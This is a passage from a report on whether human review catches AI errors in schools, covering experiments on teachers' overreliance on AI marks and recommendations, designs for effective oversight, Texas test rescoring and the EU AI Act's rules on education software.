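In the headline result, the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger when teachers thought an AI had given them. That percentage comes from dividing an estimated effect of 0.302 marks (0.300 in the paper's table) by the average gap when the marks were labelled as a colleague's. But the average gaps for the two labels in the table differ by only 0.20 marks, or about 14%.

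The larger figure comes from a regression that adjusts for teachers' subject, county, age, education, experience and usual leniency, among other things. Adjusting only for subject and county gives 0.264 marks, or 19%. Randomisation should make the two groups alike on average, so adjustment should mostly make an estimate more precise, but here the fuller adjustment increased the estimate by about half. Chance differences between the groups may have hidden part of the effect, and adjusting for them is legitimate. All the estimates are in the same direction, but their size depends on which factors are adjusted for.

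The label made no significant difference for lenient marks. However, the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone is weak evidence that the direction of the error matters. A combined analysis provides better evidence, as it found that the AI label had a significantly larger effect for harsh marks than for lenient ones. If that holds in schools, review by teachers is least effective against the errors that hurt students most.

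#### What the gap leaves out

A difference of 0.2 or 0.3 marks out of 10 is small, and much smaller than teachers' errors when the proposed mark came from a colleague. Teachers could get the correct mark by counting, but they ended up 1.4 marks away from it when the colleague's mark was harsh and 1.9 marks away when it was lenient. Goulas and colleagues think teachers moved their marks towards the proposed one, whoever gave it. Some teachers may also have given credit for effort. No group marked the same exercise without a proposed mark, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

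For the same reason, the 22% compares deference to an AI with deference to a colleague and is not an overreliance rate. The proposed mark was also always wrong, so the experiment can't measure under-reliance, and a teacher who distrusts all software would have appeared to review perfectly.

#### Why teachers deferred, and which teachers

After giving their mark, teachers rated the grader that had proposed the 5 on ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and on how well they themselves understood its reasoning. For harsh marks, ratings of ability accounted statistically for about 73% of the label's effect and ratings of responsibility for about 47%, but these shares overlap and can't be added together. For lenient marks, all five ratings worked in the opposite direction. Teachers thought less of the AI grader and corrected it more. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou's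 explanation: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result. Teachers gave the ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated an AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, though the gap was smaller for harsh ones. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

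The label had the largest effects on teachers who taught humanities (0.53 marks), were confident with technology (0.49), were under 51 (0.46) or had a postgraduate degree (0.44). Among older teachers, science and maths teachers, and those with less education or less confidence with technology, the effects were small and could be due to chance. The differences between groups are uncertain, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about them. They are a reason not to assume that younger, technologically confident teachers are the safest people to check the software, but they don't show that these teachers are the worst choice.

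### Trust is a poor guide to reliance

At the end of the survey, the Greek teachers gave their opinions of AI. Almost half used it at least once a week to prepare lessons, but they were somewhat reluctant to let it grade students. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to do so averaged −1.0, and their view of whether it would be ethical averaged −1.3. Yet as a group they deferred more to a harsh AI than to an equally harsh colleague. A school district that had only asked these teachers for their opinions might have underestimated the risk of overreliance.

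Raees and Papangelis describe how trust, which is an attitude, may not match reliance, which is behaviour. People may trust a system highly because its advice matches their own opinion, without having judged whether that advice is good. They may also distrust a system but rely on it because their job requires it. A counsellor with several hundred students can think poorly of the risk scores and still use them to decide whom to see first. Asking staff whether they trust the software therefore can't replace testing what they do when it is wrong.

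### Tutors who rejected good advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured both overreliance and under-reliance. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone judged 20 pieces of praise without AI, 20 with a verdict from the language model GPT-4, and 60 more with a verdict plus written reasons, highlighting or both. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 80% of the time.

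| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Non-tutors, no AI | Non-tutors, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong where the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| Right overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

In the top row, two-thirds of tutors answered wrongly after seeing a wrong AI verdict, but tutors also got about half of the same kind of cases wrong without any AI. The wrong verdict added 14 percentage points to the error rate for tutors and 22 for non-tutors. Assuming a wrong verdict never led anyone to the right answer, it misled about three in ten of the tutors who would otherwise have been right, and nearly half of such non-tutors.

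When the AI was right, tutors were more likely than non-tutors to overrule it. Its verdict reduced their error rate by only 4 or 5 points, compared with 9 for non-tutors. As a result, the AI raised tutors' overall accuracy by less than one point and non-tutors' by almost three.

Neither group did as well as the AI alone. A participant who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 80%, with an overreliance rate of 100%, which suggests that overreliance is not the only danger. But this result depends on the AI's accuracy. If the error rates in the table stayed the same, the verdicts would help tutors only if the AI were right more than about 76% of the time. If it were right less than about 57% of the time, tutors would make better decisions than non-tutors because they were more sceptical of the verdicts.

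The same figures show that tutors distinguished the AI's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones better when they couldn't see those verdicts. Without seeing them, tutors reached the same conclusion as the AI in 75% of the cases where it was right and 52% of those where it was wrong, a difference of 23 points. When they could see the verdicts, they agreed with the AI in 79% and 66% of those cases, a difference of 13 points. Among non-tutors, the difference was 24 points without the verdicts and 11 with them.

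Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Among tutors, overreliance rose from 66% to 75% and under-reliance fell from 21% to 16%. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, and reading them nearly doubled the time people spent on each case.

The experiment tested one narrow task, and each person saw only four wrong verdicts in each version. Chen and colleagues call the tutors "experienced", but their average age was 22. A teacher with twenty years in the classroom might be better at spotting the AI's mistakes, or less willing to reconsider her own.

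### Why people reject advice that is right

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a person, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* traces it partly to an expectation that machines should be perfect. People take a machine's mistake as proof that it doesn't work, even though they would put a colleague's mistake down to a bad day.

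Other experiments have found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which brings these findings together, the reaction depends on the task, on people's expertise and on whether they have seen errors. Non-experts are more likely to give heavy weight to an algorithm's advice.

The tutors and non-tutors fit this pattern. Early mistakes can't have discouraged the tutors from relying on the AI, because the researchers made sure that its first five suggestions were correct. Confidence in their own expertise is a more likely reason. In a school, though, staff will see mistakes. If a counsellor knows that the first three students flagged by a new early-warning system are fine, she may ignore the fourth flag even if it is right.

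Ignoring a flag is not always under-reliance. Most of Wisconsin's high-risk labels were false alarms, and if a counsellor dismissed one of these because she knew the student, she was using the system well. Low use of a system also does not prove that staff are averse to it, since they may not know what to do with the predictions.

### Trainee teachers and plausible mistakes

A language model can write a fluent paragraph about why a student is struggling, which may be harder to resist than a short mark or verdict. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and included 218 of them in the main analysis.

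The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios. For each, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it, and an answer was correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Two groups also saw AI recommendations. Half of these agreed with the experts, and the other half contained a deliberate error in equally professional language. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes, finished the work and took part in other ways. The misleading recommendation described the student as disengaged and emphasised calling on students at random.

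Trainees who saw the recommendation before answering were correct 66% of the time when it was correct and 37% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they chose both its plan and its reason in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for trainees who had to record their own answer first and about 6% expected from random guessing. Trainees who saw the recommendation first also did significantly worse than those who had no AI, so the difficulty of the scenarios can't explain all of their errors.

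The overreliance rate here was 63% by the tutoring experiment's definition. That includes the 16% of cases in which trainees gave a wrong answer other than the AI's, sometimes one that shared the AI's plan or its reason but not both. When a question has many possible wrong answers, the error rate overstates how often people copied the advice.

The trainees had little sense of when they were wrong. Those who saw misleading advice first were, on average, 77% confident in their right answers and 65% confident in their wrong ones. A school that asked staff to double-check only the decisions they felt unsure about would miss many of these errors.

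Half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong by design, and Yan revised them to make the errors plausible. The results therefore show how vulnerable people are to a convincing mistake, but not how often they will meet one. A panel also decided which answers were right, and some experienced teachers might reasonably disagree with its judgement.

### Do experts do better at their own work?

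These experiments may exaggerate overreliance, because nothing was at stake. A teacher who marks a stranger's exercise in an online survey doesn't have to face the student afterwards.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of 37 studies of AI assistance, supports this objection. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and often wanted to finish quickly, and two used experts on tasks unlike their normal work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a realistic version of their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Online workers and other lay people are the usual participants in this research, and they took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

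The objection is a good reason not to apply a rate from an online experiment directly to school staff. But the count is small and slightly inconsistent, since the three groups of studies that found bias add up to ten. The studies also differ in many ways besides who took part.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. This too was a test with a simulated system, so it can't establish how radiologists would perform when a patient's treatment depends on the reading.

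The Greek teachers were somewhere in between, because they were real teachers doing a familiar kind of task on an invented case. Their task was also unusually easy, because the list told them which answers were correct. A tired teacher with 90 essays to return by Monday has no such list. But she knows her students, and may remember that the one with the surprising 5 wrote something excellent last month. Overreliance could therefore be either worse or milder in real work.

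Ziadeh and Knoche also found that most studies showing automation bias involved forecasts, where people predict an outcome from incomplete information. Marking an exercise and judging a tutor's praise don't involve forecasting as a dropout score does, so results from those tasks may understate how readily counsellors follow a wrong risk score. That is a guess from other fields and needs testing with counsellors.

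### Records from real use

Schools already have some of the records needed to study overreliance outside experiments, because marking software can log every change a person makes to its marks. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) reports logs from Studitory, a study platform with over 5,700 registered students. Between 31 January and 7 March 2026, its AI marked 3,166 answers and users overrode 92 of those marks, or 2.9%.

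This could mean that the marks were nearly all right or that hardly anyone checked them. Let r be the share of marks that people override and e the share that are wrong. Even if every override corrected a wrong mark:

share of wrong marks left standing ≥ 1 − r / e

If 3% of Studitory's marks were wrong, users could have corrected nearly all of them. If 10% were wrong, at least 71% of the wrong marks went uncorrected, and if 20% were wrong, at least 85% did. According to the paper, the logs don't show whether users left a mark unchanged because they agreed with it or because they didn't bother to revise it.

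*CoGrader* (2025) found the opposite pattern. Instructors who used its tool to mark project reports changed or overrode about 64% of the AI's scores and comments, and all of them said they had reviewed nearly every comment. But they were in a study of the tool, so they had good reason to be thorough. The high override rate also doesn't prove good judgement, because some changes may have been matters of taste or replaced a correct score with a wrong one.

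Teachers' accounts of their own checking are even weaker evidence. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher compares the AI to a new teaching assistant and adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions." That may well be true, but the Greek teachers also reviewed the mark and made the final decision, so doing both doesn't rule out overreliance.

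These records don't include an independent judgement of the correct mark. A school could get one by having a second teacher mark a random sample of the same work without seeing the AI's mark or the first teacher's. The sample would need to be fairly large, because if the AI is wrong on 10% of marks, 200 pieces of work will contain only about 20 wrong marks. If the first teacher had corrected 10 of those 20, the true correction rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Schools that use the same product could pool their samples.

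Schools often don't keep even a log of when staff override risk scores and placement recommendations. To study overreliance on them, a school would have to record what the software advised, what the counsellor decided and how the student fared. Even then, the counsellor's decision may have changed the outcome, so the outcome may not show whether the advice was right. Marking is easier to study because the work can be marked again.

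### AI for preparing lessons

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report a large trial that randomly gave some teachers at a chain of Turkish schools an AI assistant. The teachers used it mostly to prepare lecture material, syllabuses and exercises, so the trial is not evidence of overreliance. Students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, roughly a drop from the 50th percentile to the 46th for an average student. Average academic performance did not change, but performance and confidence both fell among students of lower-performing teachers.

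According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students for ten weeks in spring 2025. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared one customised assistant with whatever teachers would have done without it.

The assistant made no decisions about individual students, and a worksheet isn't right or wrong in the way a mark is. The trial therefore produced no overreliance rate and doesn't show whether teachers would catch a wrong risk score. The researchers also didn't observe lessons or analyse the AI-generated materials, so they don't know why motivation fell. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker ones were more likely to use it unchanged.

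## Human review: when it protects students and when it does not

Software's decisions about students can be wrong even after a person has checked them, although the usual argument for letting software decide is that people can catch its mistakes. The Greek teachers, tutors and trainee teachers who let wrong advice stand were all checking it. A reviewer must notice a mistake and be able and willing to correct it, without changing too many right results to wrong ones.

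### Testing the argument

Suppose software is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong results and spoils a share s of its right ones. Her review makes decisions more accurate only if

(1 − a) × c > a × s, which is the same as c / s > a / (1 − a)

If the software is right 80% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if she is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overturn a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the tutors who saw GPT-4's verdicts while judging praise had a ratio of about 1.6, which is why they did worse than the AI alone.

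The better the software, the more discerning its reviewer has to be, but the reviewer will probably also be less careful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) describes "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a reliable system because nothing bad has happened for a long time.

If a college lets its advisers move students up but never down, the worst they can do is place a student in a harder course, which the student then fails. Given how New York's community college students fared when they started in the harder course, that risk may be worth taking even if the advisers' changes make placements less accurate overall.

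Reviewers may also be unwilling to override advice they know is discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from a model that used gender and nationality, others from a model that ignored both. Participants were told which kind they had, but they followed both equally often. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, which gave them a reason to follow whatever seemed to predict performance. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. None of them were teachers, but a school counsellor whose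 principal wants the support class full is in a similar position.

### Green's critique

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known criticism of human review. It examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and some require officials to keep their discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none of these defines the term.

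Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the software recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

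His other objection is that the promise of review makes a bad tool acceptable and provides someone to blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Gaggle's chief executive similarly blamed the school after the 13-year-old's arrest in Tennessee. If Joel loses band practice to a class he doesn't need, his district can blame the counsellor, who had until Friday to cancel.

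Green would keep people involved in decisions. Before an algorithm is adopted, he wants the agency to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and then get public approval. If officials would trust a tool only when staff frequently override it, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

One reply is that human review can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and Green himself mentions a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes. Another is that review has purposes besides accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in the fairness that oversight should serve. A student may reasonably want to hear bad news from someone who has listened to her. That is a good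 reason for staff to talk with students, but it doesn't support having a counsellor approve a list without speaking to the students on it.

School staff also often know the student, whereas a judge may have only a file and a short hearing. Joel's counsellor may know that he missed eight of his 14 days because of an operation. But teachers in Broward County knew their students and still overlooked gifted children.

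Green is right that review fails when it is mostly a formality, but his evidence doesn't show that all review fails. A district could meet his demand for proof with little time or money. Before buying a system, it could give its counsellors 100 old cases with known outcomes, show them the scores, and count how many scores they change for the better.

### What real review needs

Sterz and colleagues consider a reviewer effective if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the case, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to do the job properly. For a school, this means giving her authority, time, information the software lacks, a way to record her reasons, and protection when she disagrees.

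Authority means that the reviewer can change the result before it affects the student and that the change lasts. If the software re-enrols Joel at its next weekly update, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Schools could easily estimate how much time a reviewer has for each case, but they rarely do. A counsellor who gets 60 recommendations on Monday and has three free hours before Friday has three minutes for each, which leaves little time to read the file.

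Without extra information, a reviewer only repeats the software's work, probably less accurately. The student is usually the most useful source of that information. A five-minute talk can reveal an operation, a sick parent or a clash with band practice, none of which is likely to be in the attendance data.

Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. A school can avoid this by asking counsellors for a one-sentence reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, so that both take the same effort. If a principal questions only the counsellors who depart from the scores, the others will soon learn to follow the scores. It is safer to review a random sample of decisions, including those in which the counsellor agreed with the system.

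The choice of reviewer also matters. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must both prevent unfairness and hire the best candidates, and who may neglect the first duty for the second. For the same reason, the person who has to fill the remedial class should not decide whether Lena belongs in it.

### Designs that researchers have tested

#### Judging before seeing the advice

The most promising result from education is Yan's finding that trainee teachers who recorded their own answer first were much less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes. A smaller experiment found no such benefit. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues asked 59 trainee teachers to predict 25 students' final grades from eight facts, such as absences and earlier grades. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's forecast were no more accurate than those who saw it from the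 start, and they were less confident.

The two results are compatible. Half of the advice in Yan's study was wrong in a convincing way, while Wang and colleagues used a real forecasting model and measured accuracy across all cases. Judging first may therefore protect against a persuasive mistake without improving the average decision. The task in Wang and colleagues' study is also much closer to using a dropout score, which is a reason not to expect too much from judging first in early-warning systems.

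Results outside education are mixed for "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case themselves before accepting an AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites evidence that it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. The paper also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three versions of it failed. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own response first were still misled by false AI output. They found the step tiring and relied on the AI more once it was removed. Schools should probably reserve cognitive forcing for decisions that are hard to undo.

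#### Explanations and uncertainty

*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. That may be why written reasons made the tutors follow GPT-4 more often without making them more accurate. A counsellor can check "14 absences, two failed courses" against the register in a minute. Checking a paragraph about a student's "pattern of disengagement", which sounds more informative, would require investigating the student from scratch.

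Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from confidence scores, which show people how sure the software is. They are more hopeful about conformal prediction, in which software gives a shortlist that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, say 95%. The software decides if the shortlist has only one entry, and otherwise a person chooses from it. On some tasks, restricting people to the shortlist made the final decisions more accurate, but this work did not involve teachers.

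#### Planted errors and training

Airport scanners sometimes add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag, to keep staff alert and to measure how many weapons they miss. A school district could similarly plant false recommendations among those its staff review, provided that the software withdraws each one before it affects a student. This approach needs testing with teachers, but even 20 planted errors would be informative. If a counsellor catches 6 of them, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so the district would know that it is well below 90%.

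Planted errors can also serve as training. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's mistakes became better at spotting them. Telling staff to be careful does much less. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

#### Second readers

Texas has people rescore some of the written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes an automated engine that scores all English-language answers and then sends at least 25% of them to human scorers. These include answers the engine scored with low confidence and unusual answers, such as those with unfamiliar vocabulary. If the two scores differ, the human score counts. Human scorers must first pass a test on answers with agreed scores,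 which is more than most schools require of staff who review risk scores.

In the Netherlands, a test is used to check teachers' judgment. Primary teachers recommend a level of secondary school for each pupil, and the test then provides what a government letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2025), calls a second objective perspective. Formerly, only one in three pupils who did better on the test than their teacher had advised got a higher recommendation, according to government answers to the Tweede Kamer. Schools now have to raise the recommendation for these pupils unless they can justify not doing so. According to provisional figures quoted in a Tweede Kamer debate (2025), 10% of all pupils had their recommendation raised in 2023 and 28% in 2024. The test changed at the same time, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the new rule, but the rule very likely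 had some effect. Schools that use software can also choose whether staff must give a reason for following a score or for departing from it.

### Giving the whole case to a person or to the software

An experiment with 227 professional radiologists suggests that people often shouldn't see the software's output, although all these designs assume they should. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had the radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, then compared their readings with the combined opinion of five specialists. The paper first appeared in 2023, and its main findings remained the same after revisions in November 2025 and August 2026.

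The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their answers towards the AI's and slowed the radiologists down slightly, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their readings when the AI was confident that a problem was absent and made them worse when it was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help.

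Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A counsellor could easily make the second error. Suppose 10% of students drop out, and Joel's absences triple his odds of dropping out from 1:9 to 1:3, a chance of 25%. The counsellor works this out from the register, then sees a risk score of 25% based only on the same absences. The score adds no new information, but if she treats it as separate evidence and triples the odds again, she will put his chance of dropping out at 50%.

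The researchers then calculated whether a radiologist, the AI, or both should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. When the AI was confident, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. For one common finding, if missing it was serious enough, the best plan involved a radiologist in about half of cases, mostly without the AI's help. This plan was calculated from the experiment's data, and no hospital has tried it. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence properly, the best plan would have them work with the AI in many more cases.

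In schools, the result applies best to marking. Teachers can agree on the right mark for a sample of work, so a school can check where the software is reliable, and most of the information needed is on the page. Texas already divides its essays in roughly this way. The result applies much less well to dropout alerts, because the outcome isn't known for years, the school's help may change it, and the counsellor's knowledge of the student matters even when the software's confidence score is very high.

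Placement is an intermediate case. Software could move students up on its own, and an adviser could decide the remaining cases from the student's record and a conversation, without seeing the score. The adviser would then add evidence of her own, and software alone would not hold anyone back. The radiologists' results suggest that this would work better than showing her every score, but it needs a trial in a college.

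### Appeals by students and parents

An appeal can catch mistakes that a reviewer missed, because students know things about themselves that no one else does. But students have to know about a decision before they can appeal it, and TechDispatch (2025), a bulletin from the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that people are not always aware that an automated decision affects them. A useful notice would tell Lena that software helped to place her, which facts it used, what result would have put her in the other course, and whom to ask by what date. "Your placement reflects multiple measures" gives her nothing to dispute, but if the notice lists her school grade average as 2.1, she can reply that it was 3.1.

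The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability* says that complaint procedures for children should be available, known, accessible, affordable and child-friendly. Texas shows why access and affordability matter. A family that doubts an essay score has to go through the district, which can ask for a person to rescore it. The fee is $50 unless the score changes. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and 35% came back with higher scores. At one high school, seven students went from failing to passing. Some of them avoided a remedial English class, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team. The principal thought it unlikely that parents there, most of them on low incomes, would have risked $50 themselves.

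Across the state, districts had requested rescoring for about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, and 28% of the rescored tests received higher scores. Dallas made roughly a quarter of the requests because its superintendent had decided that risking the fees was worthwhile. At $50 for each unchanged score, the fees would have come to about $176,000. Whether a student's test was rescored therefore depended largely on her district.

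These figures don't mean the engine was wrong a third of the time, because districts pick the tests whose scores are most likely to rise, and some requests concern essays that people had scored. Rescoring also can't lower a score, so even harmless disagreement between scorers can only appear as an increase. A Texas court noted in July 2025 that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agree but not which of them was right. Still, some of the changes are hard to dismiss. Scores rose on 85% of about 450 third-grade tests from Dallas, and on nearly 40% they rose by at least four points out of ten.

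The rule that scores can only rise on appeal protects students from losing marks by appealing, but it is unfair to those who don't appeal. If scoring is partly luck, a student who appeals gets a second try and keeps the better result. Even if reviewers handle every appeal honestly, students whose families know about the procedure will end up with slightly higher scores than equally good students whose families don't.

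Schools can reduce this advantage by reviewing some results without waiting for a request. Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored English essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). A state law will require automatic rescoring by hand from 2027–28, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Automatic rescoring helps students who would never have asked, but it misses a student who is two points short because her essay was scored four points too low, so she still needs the right to appeal.

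Reviewing every student's exam can correct far more scores than appeals do. The Texas Tribune reports that in 2026 a routine review of short typed answers, none of them scored by the automated engine, raised the scores of about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million Texas exams. That is about 27,000 exams, more than four times as many as had been raised through rescoring requests by the previous July.

### Review for a hint, an alert and a placement

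A hypothetical school has 1,000 students. Its tutoring program makes 700 choices a year for each student, its early-warning system flags 230 students, and its placement rule sorts the 250 entering a new grade.

| | Tutoring hint | Early-warning alert | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 700,000 | 230 | 250 |
| What the software may do alone | Choose the next task | Put a name on a list | Move a student up |
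| What a person checks | The progress of the 100 slowest students, every six weeks | Every flag, before anyone acts on it | The 100 students the rule did not move up |
| Time per check | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Staff time a year | 50 hours | 58 hours | 50 hours |
| How a student objects | Asks the teacher | Declines the help | Appeals in writing, with a reply before the course starts |

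If reviewers spent even 20 seconds on each tutoring choice, the work would take about 3,900 hours, more than two full-time jobs, and they would still have missed Nadia's problem because it showed only in her progress over several weeks.

When the system raises an alert, the counsellor checks the facts behind it and then talks to Joel. If she can only offer him a mentor, whom he may turn down, she doesn't need a second opinion and he needs no appeal beyond saying no. If she wants to put him in the compulsory class, the decision needs the same review as a placement. Teachers should also name the students they are worried about before they see the list of flagged students, because checking the flags can't reveal students the system missed.

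In the placement column, an adviser who hasn't seen the score meets each of the 100 students, and a second adviser reads the file whenever the first wants to hold someone back. Lena gets the reasons in writing. If her appeal is still undecided when term begins, she starts in the college-level course, because leaving a course in the third week is much easier than joining it.

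## What the law requires of schools and suppliers

The legal minimum for how carefully schools must handle algorithmic decisions doesn't always match what the evidence supports. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats AI systems as products and puts most of its duties on the companies that supply them. The older GDPR gives rights to the people whose data the software uses. Britain and some American states have their own rules, and in 2026 several American school systems paused or restricted their use of AI.

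### How the AI Act sorts school software

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into categories by risk, setting stricter duties for riskier uses and banning the most dangerous. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in educational institutions, which has been illegal since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) explains that this ban covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. It therefore applies to a camera that infers boredom from students' faces, but not to a tutoring program that infers frustration from five wrong maths answers, because those answers aren't biometric data.

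The Act also bans using only profiling or personal characteristics to predict that a person will commit a crime. A European police force that kept a list like Pasco County's would probably have to show that the ban doesn't cover it.

Below the banned uses come the high-risk ones, which are legal but carry heavy duties. Annex III to the Act lists four in education:

- deciding on access or admission to an institution, or assigning students to one
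- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results "steer the learning process"
- assessing what level of education a student will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

A supplier can exempt a system on this list if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Software that sorts applications by the grade applied for could qualify, as could a program that averages a teacher's marks, because these tasks have little influence on the decision. The supplier judges whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the relevant article.

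The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting their performance or behaviour. Most software that places or assesses students does this, so the exemption will help few of its suppliers. But a system outside the four uses doesn't become high-risk just because it profiles students.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the category either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on what the supplier intends the system to do, and that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. The supplier of the software that enrols Joel in a support class therefore still has these duties, even though a counsellor has until Friday to cancel the enrolment.

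### A placement tool, a hint and a dropout score

The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

A placement tool like the one that assessed Lena clearly counts as high-risk. The Commission puts software that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes in this category, even where teachers can override it, because a wrong classification could harm a student's opportunities for a long time. The Commission also includes software used for admission to a school or assignment to a particular course within it.

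Tutoring hints are harder to classify. The Act's words about steering the learning process seem to describe adaptive tutoring exactly, but the Commission reads them as covering only summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification, and not the continuous feedback that helps a student improve. It explicitly says that adaptive learning systems and intelligent tutors should not be classified as high-risk. A critic could object that the Act contains no such limit, but the Commission would answer that evaluating "learning outcomes" means measuring achievement against a standard, and that a summative result can also steer what a student does next.

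The hints in Nadia's program and its choice of the next problem are outside the high-risk category. Its diagnostic test may be high-risk, because it started her on fourth-grade material and the Commission counts placement tests that determine a starting level as high-risk. However, it is debatable whether a starting unit in a tutoring program is a "level of education". If the program also gives her teacher a graded report on each unit, and the teacher uses the reports to set her grade for the term, it is high-risk under one of the Commission's examples. A supplier can't avoid this by splitting the product into modules, because the Commission would assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

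The Commission leaves tutors out mainly because they generally don't make final decisions about a student's path. None of the hints Nadia received was a final decision about hers, but she still lost most of a year of maths.

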